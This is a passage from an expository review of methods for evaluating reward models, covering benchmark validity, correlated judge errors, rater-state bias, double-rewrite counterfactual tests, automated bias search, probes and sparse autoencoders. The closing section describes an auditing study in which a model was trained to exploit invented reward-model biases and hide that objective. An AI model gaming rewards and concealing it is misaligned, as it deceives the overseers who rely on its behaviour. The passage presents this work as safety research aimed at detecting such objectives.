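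Individual models can differ even more. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compiles scores in which Eurus-RM-7B beats Starling-RM-34B 58.1 to 45.5 on RewardBench 2 but loses 59.6 to 62.8 on PPE's votes. Perhaps Starling is better at predicting what people like and worse at recognising what is correct. If so, both benchmarks are working properly and a developer has to decide which trait matters.

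### A benchmark for personal taste

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) was designed to measure how well a reward model follows a particular user's wishes, which other benchmarks miss. It uses 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the user wanted from the answer. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that met the user's criteria and one that avoided them. The two answers were meant to be equally good in general and to differ only in how well they suited the user.

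Five people checked this by scoring the answers from 1 to 5. On the personal criteria, the preferred answers averaged 4.84 to 4.93 across three subject areas, and the rejected ones 1.44 to 1.49. Ma and colleagues conclude that personal fit is the main difference. But the preferred answers also scored higher on general helpfulness, averaging 4.89 to 4.97 against 4.30 to 4.55. The researchers divided the answers among the five people, so the averages don't show how well two of them would have agreed.

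The results suggest that this smaller difference matters. By default, the reward models received the question and the answers but no profile of the user, so they had little to go on beyond what the question revealed. Yet the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, chose the preferred answer 72 to 76% of the time. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between personal criteria and what people like in general. That is plausible, but it also means that a good score in this setting is poor evidence that a model can follow individual wishes. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the benchmark has a problem with discriminant validity.

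### When a second judge adds little

A second judge that agrees with the first adds less evidence when the two make the same mistakes. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) gives figures for estimating how often language models share mistakes. It compared the verdicts of several models with those of human raters on whether the claims in 7,793 summaries were supported by the original articles. The models matched 70 to 74% of the human labels, and two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time.

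Suppose that, judged by the human labels, one of these two was right 74% of the time and the other 70%. Their error rates, 26% and 30%, add up to 56%. They disagreed on 11% of the summaries, and on each of those exactly one was wrong. The remaining 45 points come from summaries that both got wrong, each counted twice, so both were wrong on 22.5% of all summaries. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on only 7.8%. The correlation between their errors is about 0.73.

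When the two judges agreed, their verdict was right 75% of the time, hardly more often than the first judge's alone. If their errors had been independent instead of overlapping, it would have been right 87% of the time.

Some of these shared errors may be errors in the labels, because two correct judges will both look wrong when the label is wrong. The human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If their errors were independent, about 16% of the labels would be wrong. Two judges who agreed 89% of the time and made independent errors would then match about 80% of the labels, not the observed 70 to 74%. So either the judges share mistakes or the raters do, and both make agreement less reliable.

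Reward models have many opportunities to share mistakes. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists ten models from the RewardBench ranking of September 2025, all built on networks from just two families, Gemma 2 and Llama 3. *RewardBench 2* found that reward models slightly favour text written by their own base network. The reward models ranked answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, and the preference remained when the comparison included only reward models with the same training data.

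Reward models may also agree because they share training data. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, for example, was trained on preference pairs from Skywork's collection, with ratings added by GPT-4o of how much better each preferred answer was. If INF-ORM and a Skywork model both prefer an answer, they may have learned that preference from the same labels.

The same overlap may exist between a reward model and a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* trained reward models on two data sets, Skywork and Tulu, the second of which consists of 270,000 preferences chosen by GPT-4o. With each of five base networks of 7 or 8 billion parameters, training on Tulu data led to scores 8.5 to 12.9 points higher on the factuality questions than training on Skywork data. GPT-4o also helped to label those questions, so some of the advantage could come from learning its judgements, though the Tulu data may also be better for teaching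 models to recognise facts. Testing the models on factuality questions labelled by human experts could separate these explanations.

Reward models built on the same family of networks can still disagree. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 language models three times, once by their results on tests with checkable answers and once by each of two reward models' scores for their open-ended answers. One reward model is private and was developed at Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena. The other is a public model from Skywork. Both are built on Qwen3 networks. The table gives the correlations between the rankings.

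| Rankings compared | Coding | Maths | Other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena's reward model and checkable answers | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Skywork's reward model and checkable answers | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| The two reward models | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.35 |

The bottom row has the highest figures only in maths, whereas it would have them in every subject if a common method or network dominated. In coding and other knowledge, Arena's model agrees better with the checkable answers than with Skywork's model, so Skywork's is the likelier source of the disagreement. However, the lower correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 18 language models. The same Skywork model had scored a respectable 78.4 on RewardBench 2.

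For everyday questions, which have no checkable answers, the rankings based on the two reward models correlated at only 0.25. Nobody can tell from that figure alone which ranking is better. Where checkable answers existed, Li and colleagues combined them with the reward scores, and the rankings based on the two reward models then correlated at 0.84 to 0.99. Combining them helps produce a stable ranking, but the higher correlation isn't evidence that the reward models agree, because both rankings include the same checkable answers.

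### Older metrics as a second opinion

Developers could compare a reward model with a system of different origin, such as the automatic quality measures, called metrics, that translation and summarisation researchers have built for decades. Gehrmann argues that these metrics and reward models do much the same job, although researchers working on one rarely cite those working on the other.

He tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on difficult pairs from a multilingual reward-model benchmark. The task was to identify the translation that human evaluators had rated higher. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

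| Translation | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 71 | 62 | 59 |
| English to German | 61 | 69 | 68 |
| Chinese to English | 77 | 76 | 59 |
| English to Chinese | 80 | 79 | 86 |

CometKiwi was clearly the best judge in one translation direction, nearly tied for first in another, and did much worse than the best in both directions into English. This makes it useful for judging translations out of English, particularly since it was built on a different network and for a narrower purpose, though it isn't a better judge overall.

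On the summaries, a metric trained for the task correlated with the human ratings at 0.59, compared with 0.42 to 0.50 for the language models. However, it was trained on ratings from the same collection as the test, so it may have been better at recognising unsupported claims or better at imitating these particular raters. Gehrmann concludes that it is still unclear whether language-model judges have caught up with dedicated metrics on this task.

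He also raises a more basic doubt about general benchmarks, which is that a reward model often has to reflect its developer's own policies, such as which requests to refuse. Two developers may legitimately want different scores for the same answer, and then no single set of labels can be right for both.

### How much belongs to the instrument

Even a single judge can give different results depending on how someone asks the question. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, tried to measure this effect. The study concerns what language models themselves appear to prefer, for example about being shut down or losing their memory between conversations, rather than reward models. Earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions, but they had used different models, questions and ways of asking, so nobody could tell which of these caused the conflict.

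Hung kept the models and the 15 outcomes fixed and changed only the way of asking, which he calls the instrument. With the first instrument, the model chose between two outcomes. With the next two, Hung offered the model points on increasingly unfavorable terms and recorded when it stopped accepting them. With the fourth, the model gave an exchange rate between outcomes, and with the fifth, it predicted its own choice. Hung tested every combination five times on each of eight models.

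In the analysis, 12.4% of the variation between models in how they rank the outcomes stayed the same across instruments, and 87.6% changed with the instrument. In simulated data with no instrument effect, the changing share stayed below 36.5% in 95% of cases, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Hung also estimated the reliability of an average over several instruments. With five instruments, it was 0.348 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a ratio of stable to unstable variation of 0.348/0.652, or 0.53. A reliability of 0.80 requires a ratio of 0.80/0.20, or 4, which is 7.5 times as high. The ratio grows in proportion to the number of instruments, so this would take about 38 of them.

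The main analysis covers only five of the eight models because the other three gave too few usable answers. The instruments may also measure different traits, since willingness to pay isn't quite the same as a choice. If so, some of the 87.6% comes from that difference and not from a fault in the method.

The same design works for reward models, though the percentages don't carry over. Developers can keep the answers and the reward model fixed, change how they ask for the judgement, and check which judgements stay the same. In a small example from PPE, Claude 3.5 picked the correct answer in 68% of pairs with one set of judging instructions and 59% with another. In maths, the figures were 86% and 63%. A benchmark score for such a judge therefore depends on both the model and its instructions. *RewardBench 2* tried two ways of questioning each language-model judge and reported the better result,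 which slightly inflates their scores. *LegalRewardBench* handles one such effect, the order of the answers, more neutrally by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

A standard reward model takes no judging instructions, so differences in instructions can't affect its results. But the results can still depend on the test's format, such as whether the wrong answers contain natural or planted mistakes.

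### Auditing the raters

Human labels need checking too, usually by measuring how often raters agree. For Anthropic's widely used data on helpful and harmless answers, Wang, He and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 63%. If every pair had a right answer and the raters made independent errors, this rate would mean each rater was wrong about a quarter of the time. But raters may also disagree because they want different things, without either making an error. Raters who share a bias can also agree often and still be wrong.

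*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes an audit for one possible source of shared bias, the condition raters are in while they work. Most research on rater bias looks at stable characteristics such as background and beliefs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk ask whether the same person might judge differently after hours of stressful or distressing material. They call a lasting change of this kind a *rater state shift*, or a *rater state confound* if it affects the recorded label.

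Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is more soothing. Rested raters choose each half the time, while strained raters choose the soothing one 70% of the time. If 40% of the votes come from strained raters, the soothing answer gets 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 70%, or 58%, of the votes. A reward model trained on these votes will score the soothing answer about 0.32 points higher. As with any shared bias, more votes of the same kind won't remove this advantage.

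This happens even if the raters' states are independent. If the states are correlated, for instance because everyone on a shift has seen the same material, the developers would also be too confident in the biased average. By a standard formula, 100 votes with a correlation of just 0.05 between any two contain about as much information as 17 independent votes.

This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that most public evidence of psychological strain concerns people who moderate harmful content, and less concerns people who rank chatbot answers. Some workers may do both jobs and carry the strain from one to the other. Existing preference data can rarely be used to test the hypothesis, because they usually don't record breaks, workload or what a rater saw earlier, and often don't identify the rater.

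Companies that run their own labelling could test more directly whether rating conditions affect votes. They could assign pairs at random to the start or end of a shift, or to raters who have just done different kinds of work, and compare the votes. Random assignment would make the two sets of pairs similar on average, so a systematic difference in the votes would have to come from the conditions. The comparison doesn't require a reward model or agreement about which answers are better.

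## Changing one feature of an answer at a time

Testers can edit an answer, score it again with the reward model and see how the score changes. This is a cleaner experiment than randomly assigning raters to different working conditions, which can show whether those conditions change how they vote.

It takes less work to score many answers and see which features go with high scores. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, look for bias partly by correlating answer length with predicted reward. This correlation would be positive if the reward model rewarded length, but also if the longer answers in the sample were more often correct, or if prompts that call for long answers happened to have higher scores overall, which the Bradley-Terry formula allows.

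The correlation can even suggest the wrong direction of effect. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of +0.27 between length and score for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench 2. Yet when a language model padded correct answers to maths problems, this reward model became less likely to prefer them to incorrect ones. The two results come from different questions, so they don't contradict each other. But a developer who saw only the correlation might have added a length penalty and made the fault in maths worse.

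### Rewriting an answer twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) define the effect of a feature as the average change in score when an answer gains the feature and stays the same in every other respect. Nobody has such pairs of answers, so they ask GPT-4o to rewrite each answer and change only one feature, such as its length. But GPT-4o makes other changes too. It nearly always corrects typos, so comparing an original with its rewrite measures the combined effect of length and better spelling.

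Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. If the original is long, GPT-4o first makes it short and then makes the short version long again. The testers compare the scores of the two rewrites and ignore the original's. Both rewrites have corrected spelling, so its effect cancels out. The calculation for each answer depends on whether the original has the feature:

- *It has the feature:* effect = score after removing and restoring the feature − score after removing it
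- *It lacks the feature:* effect = score after adding the feature − score after adding and removing it

The estimate is the average over all the answers. Here is an invented example with two answers, of which only the long one contains typos:

| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3.0 (long, with typos) | 4.0 (short) | 4.5 (long) |
| Answer B | 3.5 (short, no typos) | 4.2 (long) | 3.5 (short) |

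The estimate uses only the four rewrites' scores. The effect of length is 4.5 − 4.0 = 0.5 for answer A and 4.2 − 3.5 = 0.7 for answer B, or 0.6 on average. Comparing the two originals would give 3.0 − 3.5 = −0.5, wrongly suggesting that length lowers the score. Comparing each original with its first rewrite would give −1.0 for A and 0.7 for B, an average of −0.15, which also has the wrong sign.

Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite is right on average under two assumptions. The first is that rewriting errors are alike in both directions. If GPT-4o made the tone warmer when it lengthened an answer but not when it shortened one, and the reward model gave warmth 0.3 points, the measured effect of length for answer A would be 0.8 instead of 0.5. The second is that side changes, such as better spelling, add the same amount to the score whether or not the answer has the feature. If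 a reward model gave longer answers higher scores only when they were badly spelled, the double rewrite would not detect this, because both rewrites are well spelled.

Testers can look for such problems by reading the rewrites, though Reber and colleagues accept that judging them is subjective. For example, when they asked for a more negative version of a neutral question about folding clothes, they got a question about folding clothes so that they are "annoyingly the same size".

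### Checking the method against known effects

To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed features whose true effect they knew. They took film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review should hardly affect its score. One review scored −7.6 with its typos, −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, and −5.6 again after a second rewrite. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites suggests that it has no effect. As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from comparing originals and from single rewrites moved further from zero, but the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to it.

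In another check, the researchers replaced the reward model with a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative, for which length should matter very little. They then selected reviews so that positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. The estimated effect of length again stayed near zero with the double rewrite, but it drifted slightly with the single rewrite and changed a lot when the original reviews were compared.

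These checks are encouraging but fairly easy for the method to pass. In the first check, GPT-4o corrects typos whichever direction it is rewriting in, so the assumption about errors holds almost by design. The rewriter has far more opportunity to make different errors in each direction when it changes an attribute like helpfulness.

With real reward models and unaltered data, comparing original answers gave much larger estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did, and smaller estimates of the effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards length may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons. They also tested a model designed to correct several of another model's biases, including its preference for length. By their estimate, the improvement was smaller than it looked, and the new model may have started to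 penalise complexity.

The paper prints eight randomly chosen examples of length rewrites, with scores from ArmoRM. Their average effect of length is 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with a double one. In one example, a short and carelessly typed answer about video games scored 0.117. The lengthened version scored 0.155, and it still scored 0.147 after GPT-4o shortened it again. About four fifths of the gain therefore did not come from length. Eight examples are too few to estimate the effect, but they show how much the choice between a single and a double rewrite can change the result.

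### What recent reward models respond to

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Four were recent and near the top of the RewardBench 2 ranking, and the fifth was an older model built on a network called DeBERTa. To test the effect of length, they used school maths problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming less correct. For each problem, a language model generated a correct answer, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. It then expanded the correct answer to an average of 477 words.

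The extra words affected all five models, but in different directions. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance with answers of normal length, yet usually preferred the correct answer once it was padded. Several of the newer models preferred the incorrect answer more often when the correct one was padded. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. The researchers didn't correct for rewriting errors, so some of the penalty could be for clumsy writing introduced with the padding.

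Tone is easier to change on its own, because a fixed phrase can be added without having a language model rewrite the answer. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers and left others direct. Adding the phrase to the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored wrong answers higher without the phrase than with it, so they penalised doubt even where it was justified.

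When the researchers moved the correct option to a different place in a list, the results changed by 2 to 28%, depending on the model.

Researchers can also change the question and leave the answers alone. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer, either right or wrong, only to questions that the reward model had got right without a suggestion. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model then preferred the suggested answer.

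| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| Skywork, Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |

When the user suggested a wrong answer, the AllenAI model got more than half of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. The right-hand column, where the user suggested the correct answer, is a check on the test itself. A correct suggestion shouldn't cause errors, but four of the five models got between 4 and 40% of the questions they had previously answered correctly wrong. Perhaps any extra text in the prompt disturbs the scores, or some of the original successes were lucky. Either would also explain some of the errors in the left-hand column.

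The same paper reports that all five reward models favour or penalise the writing styles of particular language models. The average correlation is only about 0.1, though it reaches 0.2 to 0.4 for some. No one edited the answers in this case, so the correlation may arise because answers that resemble one language model's writing are also better or worse than others.

### Who chooses the features

All these tests start from a feature that somebody suspected. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five style biases drawn from earlier work or its own experiments. Length and paragraph breaks are popular partly because a program can count them. *BiasScope* (2026) criticises studies of language-model judges for mostly confirming known biases, and uses one language model to introduce possible biases into test data to see which of them affect another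 model's verdicts.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) applies a similar idea to reward models. A language model writes descriptions of possible biases and refines them over several rounds. The search rediscovered known biases and also found that Skywork-V2-8B often favours answers with redundant spacing, which few people would have thought to test for. More worryingly, it found that the reward model often favours answers with invented content.

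In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to explain a reward model's choices. The explainer is given a question, two answers and which of them the reward model scored higher, and it describes features that might account for the difference, such as "provides a step-by-step explanation". To test each description, a second language model adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. He and colleagues train the explainer to prefer descriptions that pass both tests.

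They then evaluated it on 300 new pairs of answers. The table shows the results, in per cent, for an explainer with 4 billion parameters. The first column of figures shows how often a judge could tell from the description alone which original answer had scored higher.

| Reward model | Judge picks the original winner | Adding the feature raises the score | Removing it lowers the score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
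| FsfairX | 92 | 65 | 59 | 48 |
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 86 | 59 | 52 | 41 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 87 | 56 | 53 | 43 |

The gap between the first and last columns is the most instructive result. The explainer knows which answer won, so it can help the judge by describing anything that distinguishes the winner, such as its bullet points, whether or not that feature affects the reward model's score. Editing the answers is a harder test, and more than half of the descriptions fail it. Training still clearly helped, since GPT-4o, which had no such training, passed both tests 35 to 38% of the time. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of descriptions would pass both.

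Passing both tests doesn't prove that a description is right. He and colleagues use single rewrites, without Reber's correction, and count any change in the expected direction, however small. Requiring a description to pass both tests gives some protection, because an editor that improved every answer it touched would help the description pass the first test but make it fail the second. This requirement gives no protection when the side changes go in opposite directions.

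One of the paper's examples shows how the first test can change two features at once. The question is why cattle can fly, and the description is that the better answer responds directly before giving context. The editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a confused answer that had mentioned cattle having wings, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The new sentence is direct, but it also states the correct fact, so the edit doesn't show which of the two raised the score. The second test isolated directness more cleanly: the editor moved the same fact from the start of the other answer to the end, and the score fell from 7.1 to 5.8.

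He and colleagues also used the descriptions to repair reward models. For RM-Mistral-7B, they added suspected biases to rejected answers and trained the model to keep rejecting those answers. Its score on a reward-hacking benchmark rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 76.2, so most of the gain didn't depend on knowing the biases.

### Rivals that nobody has named

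A good edit can settle whether a specific rival hypothesis is true, such as that the reward model ranks answers by length. If padding changes scores by at most 0.05 points, and better and worse answers typically differ by 1.5, the hypothesis is false for these answers. If padding adds 2 points, length can override quality. The tester doesn't have to trust the reward model beforehand, but does have to check the rewritten answers.

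A feature can affect the scores of individual answers even when its average effect is near zero, because increases and decreases can cancel out. For example, padding might raise the scores of casual answers by half a point and lower those of technical answers by the same amount. Reber and colleagues calculate separate averages for answers that originally had the feature and answers that lacked it, and these can differ substantially. Testers can also group the answers in other ways, but they have to think of which groups to compare.

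Some features can also matter only in combination. Oprea and Bâra report that individual features had weak effects in their analysis, but that interactions between features influenced what the models learned. With 20 features that are each present or absent, there are 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. Changing one feature at a time tests very few of these combinations.

Clean results on every feature tested therefore favour the tracking hypothesis only over those rivals. Automated search makes the list of tested rivals longer and less dependent on one person's imagination, but it misses biases that a language model can't put into words. RewardExplainer is also unlikely to suggest a feature that all the existing answers share or all lack, because it works from differences between them.

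Testers could estimate how many biases a search has missed with a method that ecologists use to count animals. If two searches each find 20 biases and 10 of these are the same, the second search has found half of the biases on the first list, so it has probably found about half of all the biases. That puts the total at around 40, of which the two searches together have found 30. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that every bias is equally easy to find. Two language models trained on similar text would probably miss the same biases, and their large overlap would make the list look more complete than it is.

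### When people partly want the feature

A reward model that responds to length is not necessarily at fault, because people often want a longer answer when it contains something they need. A language model cannot follow the instruction "make this longer and change nothing else", since the extra words must either add content or repeat what is there. Reber and colleagues point out that changing the rewriting instruction changes the attribute being measured. An instruction that mentions only length does not specify whether the language model should add detail or padding.

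The remedy is to split the feature. Suppose a short answer on descaling a kettle forgets to say that you should rinse it afterwards. A tester could make three longer versions with the same number of extra words:

| Version | Invented score |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 |
| With repetition | 2.3 |
| With the history of the kettle | 3.1 |
| With the instruction to rinse | 3.2 |

The reward model gives 0.3 points for extra words alone and much more for extra information, but it hardly distinguishes between information that the user needs and information that they don't. Measuring only the overall effect of length would have hidden this. The tester could measure the length of each version with a word counter, but needed to know about kettles to say which addition was useful. For harder questions, deciding which information is useful is a judgement about the intended goal, and it needs the same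 independent support as any other label.

Fein and colleagues avoid much of this problem by tying their standard to correctness. A reward model can have a preference about length, as long as extra words don't make it prefer a wrong answer to a right one. On confidence, it should rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hesitant correct one, a hesitant wrong one and a direct wrong one. This standard works where somebody knows the right answer, and they acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing.

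He and colleagues rely on human preferences instead. They count a feature as a possible bias if it passes both editing tests and the reward model's choice in that pair differs from a person's. They identify six biases this way in RM-Mistral-7B, including a preference for precise statements of uncertainty. Adding "roughly 80–90% confidence" to a forecast without any basis for the figure, as in their example, is a fault, but adding a justified range would improve the forecast. The filter also misses any bias that the reward model shares with the raters, such as a preference for padding.

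A reward model can help a feature spread without rewarding it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes several reward models that gave slightly lower scores, on average, to answers containing the keyword "AI" when the content was similar. The researchers then used them to choose among answers from a policy that wrote systematically better answers when it used the keyword, so choosing the best answers also meant choosing the keyword. An editing test would correctly show that these reward models don't favour the keyword, since its link with quality came from the policy.

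## Evidence from inside the model, checked on planted objectives

Editing an answer shows whether a reward model's score changes, but not how the network produces that change. Testers who have the model's weights can also examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes while producing a score. These might reveal a bias that nobody thought to test by editing answers.

### Reading activations with a probe

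The last layer of a standard reward model turns a question and an answer into a list of activations, often several thousand of them. The score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the reward model's activations using its own weights. Testers collect activations for answers that people have labelled, for instance as correct or incorrect, and train the probe to predict the labels, leaving the reward model unchanged. If the probe can predict correctness for new answers, the activations contain information about correctness or about something that tends to accompany it.

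Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built a benchmark called MRMBench from six tasks of this kind, which probe reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each task had roughly 10,000 to 15,000 training examples. When each task had two possible labels, probes on a reward model called GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 79.6% accuracy. A baseline on the same Llama network, without the large-scale preference training, reached 75.2%, so most of the information the probes used was available without that training.

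Some of the accuracies may be poor evidence about the reward models. Five of the eleven reward models in the main results score exactly 90.9% on complexity, although they range from 2 to 8 billion parameters. A likely explanation is that about 91% of the test answers have the same label and the probes for these five models always predict it. Huo and colleagues merged labels to make the classes more even, but that may not have worked for complexity.

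A probe can also succeed by reading information that has no effect on the score. Suppose a reward model had only two activations, h₁ for correctness and h₂ for verbosity, and its score was 3h₁ + 0h₂. A probe could read verbosity perfectly from h₂, even though verbosity would never change the score. The probe's success would show that the model contains information about verbosity, but not that the model uses it in scoring, which is what the hypothesis that scores follow length requires.

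Huo and colleagues try to identify which qualities a reward model uses with a method they call inference-time probing. For each quality, they find the typical activations of answers with each label, then measure how far a new answer's activations are from them. They interpret a short distance as a sign that the score relies on that quality. But the calculation doesn't use the weights that produce the score. In the two-activation example, changing h₂ would change the distances but not the score.

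The distances did help with training a policy. When Huo and colleagues trained one with a reward model, they skipped any answer whose activations were far from all the typical points. In one run, the resulting policy had a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they skipped the same number of answers at random. A long distance probably indicates an unusual answer, which the reward model is less likely to score correctly. The method can therefore flag unfamiliar answers, but it doesn't identify the reasons behind a score.

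### Splitting activations into features

A probe can look only for qualities that the tester already has labels for. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels to begin with. It is a separate network with two halves. The encoder converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers called features, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Training minimises

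squared error of the rebuilt activations + λ × sum of the features

The features can't be negative, so the second term pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how strongly. Researchers hope that each of the few remaining features will correspond to something a person can recognise. A person, or more often another language model, then reads the passages where a feature is most active and labels the feature.

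Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used autoencoders to study six reward models that favour answers with Markdown formatting, such as bold text and bullet points. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 mini writes 500 formatted answers and a plain version of each with the same words.
2. The researchers run both versions through the reward model and pick the ten features that are most strongly and consistently higher for the formatted one.
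3. While the reward model scores new answers, they set these ten features to zero, rebuild the activations and let the rest of the network continue from there.

Step 3 tests whether the reward model uses the features. RM-Bench, described earlier, suits this test well because it pairs right and wrong answers in different styles. The right answer has better formatting in easy pairs, the wrong answer has better formatting in hard pairs, and both have the same formatting in normal pairs. If the features represent formatting and the reward model uses them, zeroing them should lower accuracy on easy pairs, raise it on hard ones and barely affect it on normal ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a reward model from Skywork.

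| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 |
| Ten features set to zero | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 |
| Average difference subtracted | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 |

The second row fits the prediction. Across all six reward models, accuracy fell by 5.1 points on easy pairs and 1.0 on normal pairs, and rose by 7.3 on hard pairs.

The last row shows why the other pairs matter. Here the researchers subtracted the average difference between the activations for formatted and plain answers, without using an autoencoder. The altered reward model then preferred plain answers almost regardless of content, and its accuracy on normal pairs was close to chance. A tester who looked only at the hard pairs would have thought this a much better repair.

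Altering activations has side effects, as rewriting an answer does. An autoencoder never rebuilds activations perfectly, and rebuilding alone changed the reward models' scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points in the layers that Sun and colleagues used. A fair baseline is therefore a model whose activations have been rebuilt with every feature left in place. The pattern across the three kinds of pairs is also some evidence against general damage as the explanation, since such damage would be unlikely to raise accuracy on the hard pairs.

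The method was also limited to the first ten layers, because Sun and colleagues used autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the base Llama network, and these reconstructed the reward models' activations poorly in later layers. They think this is probably because preference training had changed the later layers more. If so, the autoencoders work worst in the layers that matter most for finding out what a reward model learned from its labels.

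*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that each score can be traced to a small number of features. This makes it much easier to tell which features the model uses. But it also produces a new reward model, which may not share the faults of the one developers wanted to examine. The features also still need correct labels.

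### When the label on a feature is wrong

In one example from Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini gave a feature the misleading label "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". The passages that activated the feature most were about a podcast, house paint and air conditioning, and they all contained the pair of asterisks that marks bold text. The feature responds to punctuation, so a tester who trusted the label might wrongly conclude that the reward model values clear descriptions.

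Even a sensible label may not cover everything a feature does. Sun and colleagues took the features they had found in the Skywork model and set them to zero in Tulu, a reward model built on the same base network. Accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on hard pairs but fell from 73.8% to 63.4% on normal pairs, where formatting couldn't have helped. In Tulu, these features seem to carry something the reward model needs to judge content.

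Testing whether a feature's label is correct and testing whether the reward model uses the feature are therefore separate tasks. To test the label, testers can write new passages, some with the supposed property and some without, and check which ones activate the feature. To test use, they can alter the feature and see whether the score changes. If it does, the feature affects the score, even if the label is wrong.

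*SAFER* (2025) tests features of a reward model through its training data. It keeps the features with the top rating for relevance to safety, then uses them to choose which pairs to change when corrupting a set of preference pairs in one experiment and cleaning it in another. If the features were unrelated to how the model judges safety, choosing pairs this way should work no better than choosing them at random.

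### Is this evidence independent of behaviour?

A tester can read a reward model's activations without looking at its score, but nearly always needs labelled examples to interpret them. Those labels may have the same faults as the reward model, so the activations may not be a separate source of evidence.

Huo and colleagues took their helpfulness labels from an existing collection of ratings. If raters tend to mistake length for helpfulness, a reward model trained on similar raters' choices will learn about length, and a probe trained on the ratings will learn to detect it. The probe's results will then wrongly suggest that the model has learned to recognize helpfulness, because both were trained on the same mistake.

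The labels can even come from a reward, as in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), which studies the activations of a language model, not a reward model. It labels a piece of reasoning good if its reward was at least 2.0 and bad if it was at most 0.5, with 1,000 examples of each. The good examples were also longer, so a feature that separates the two groups might respond to sound reasoning, to length, or to whether the solution is finished. The paper acknowledges that its labels are a proxy. A tester who took such labels from the reward model under test would make the mistake of checking that model against its own scores.

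Formatting is a much better case because a simple program can confirm that one version of an answer contains Markdown and the other doesn't, whatever the reward model has learned. Sun and colleagues ran such a check and also read 50 random pairs to make sure the content was the same.

The last step, altering a feature and measuring the score, is still a test of behaviour. It complements tests that edit the answers because it has different errors. A language model that rewrites an answer may also correct its spelling, while an autoencoder may distort unrelated activations. If both methods show that formatting raises scores by a similar amount, it is hard to think of a single error that would explain both.

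### Trying the tools where the answer is known

The makers of Sober's tuberculosis kits measured the kits' error rates on people whose health they already knew. Similarly, researchers can deliberately train a goal or bias into a model and ask testers who don't know about it to find it. Researchers call such a model a *model organism*, after the flies and mice used in biology, and the search an *auditing game*.

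The best-known game is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). The model they studied was a policy, although its planted objective was about reward models. They taught it 52 invented claims about what reward models score highly, for example that recipes score higher when they include chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. They trained it to exploit these supposed biases and then to hide that it was doing so.

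Four teams looked for the planted objective. The three that had the model's weights and training data found it, using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to draw the objective out, and searches of the training data. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. Because the successful teams also had the training data, the result doesn't show what autoencoders could have achieved alone.

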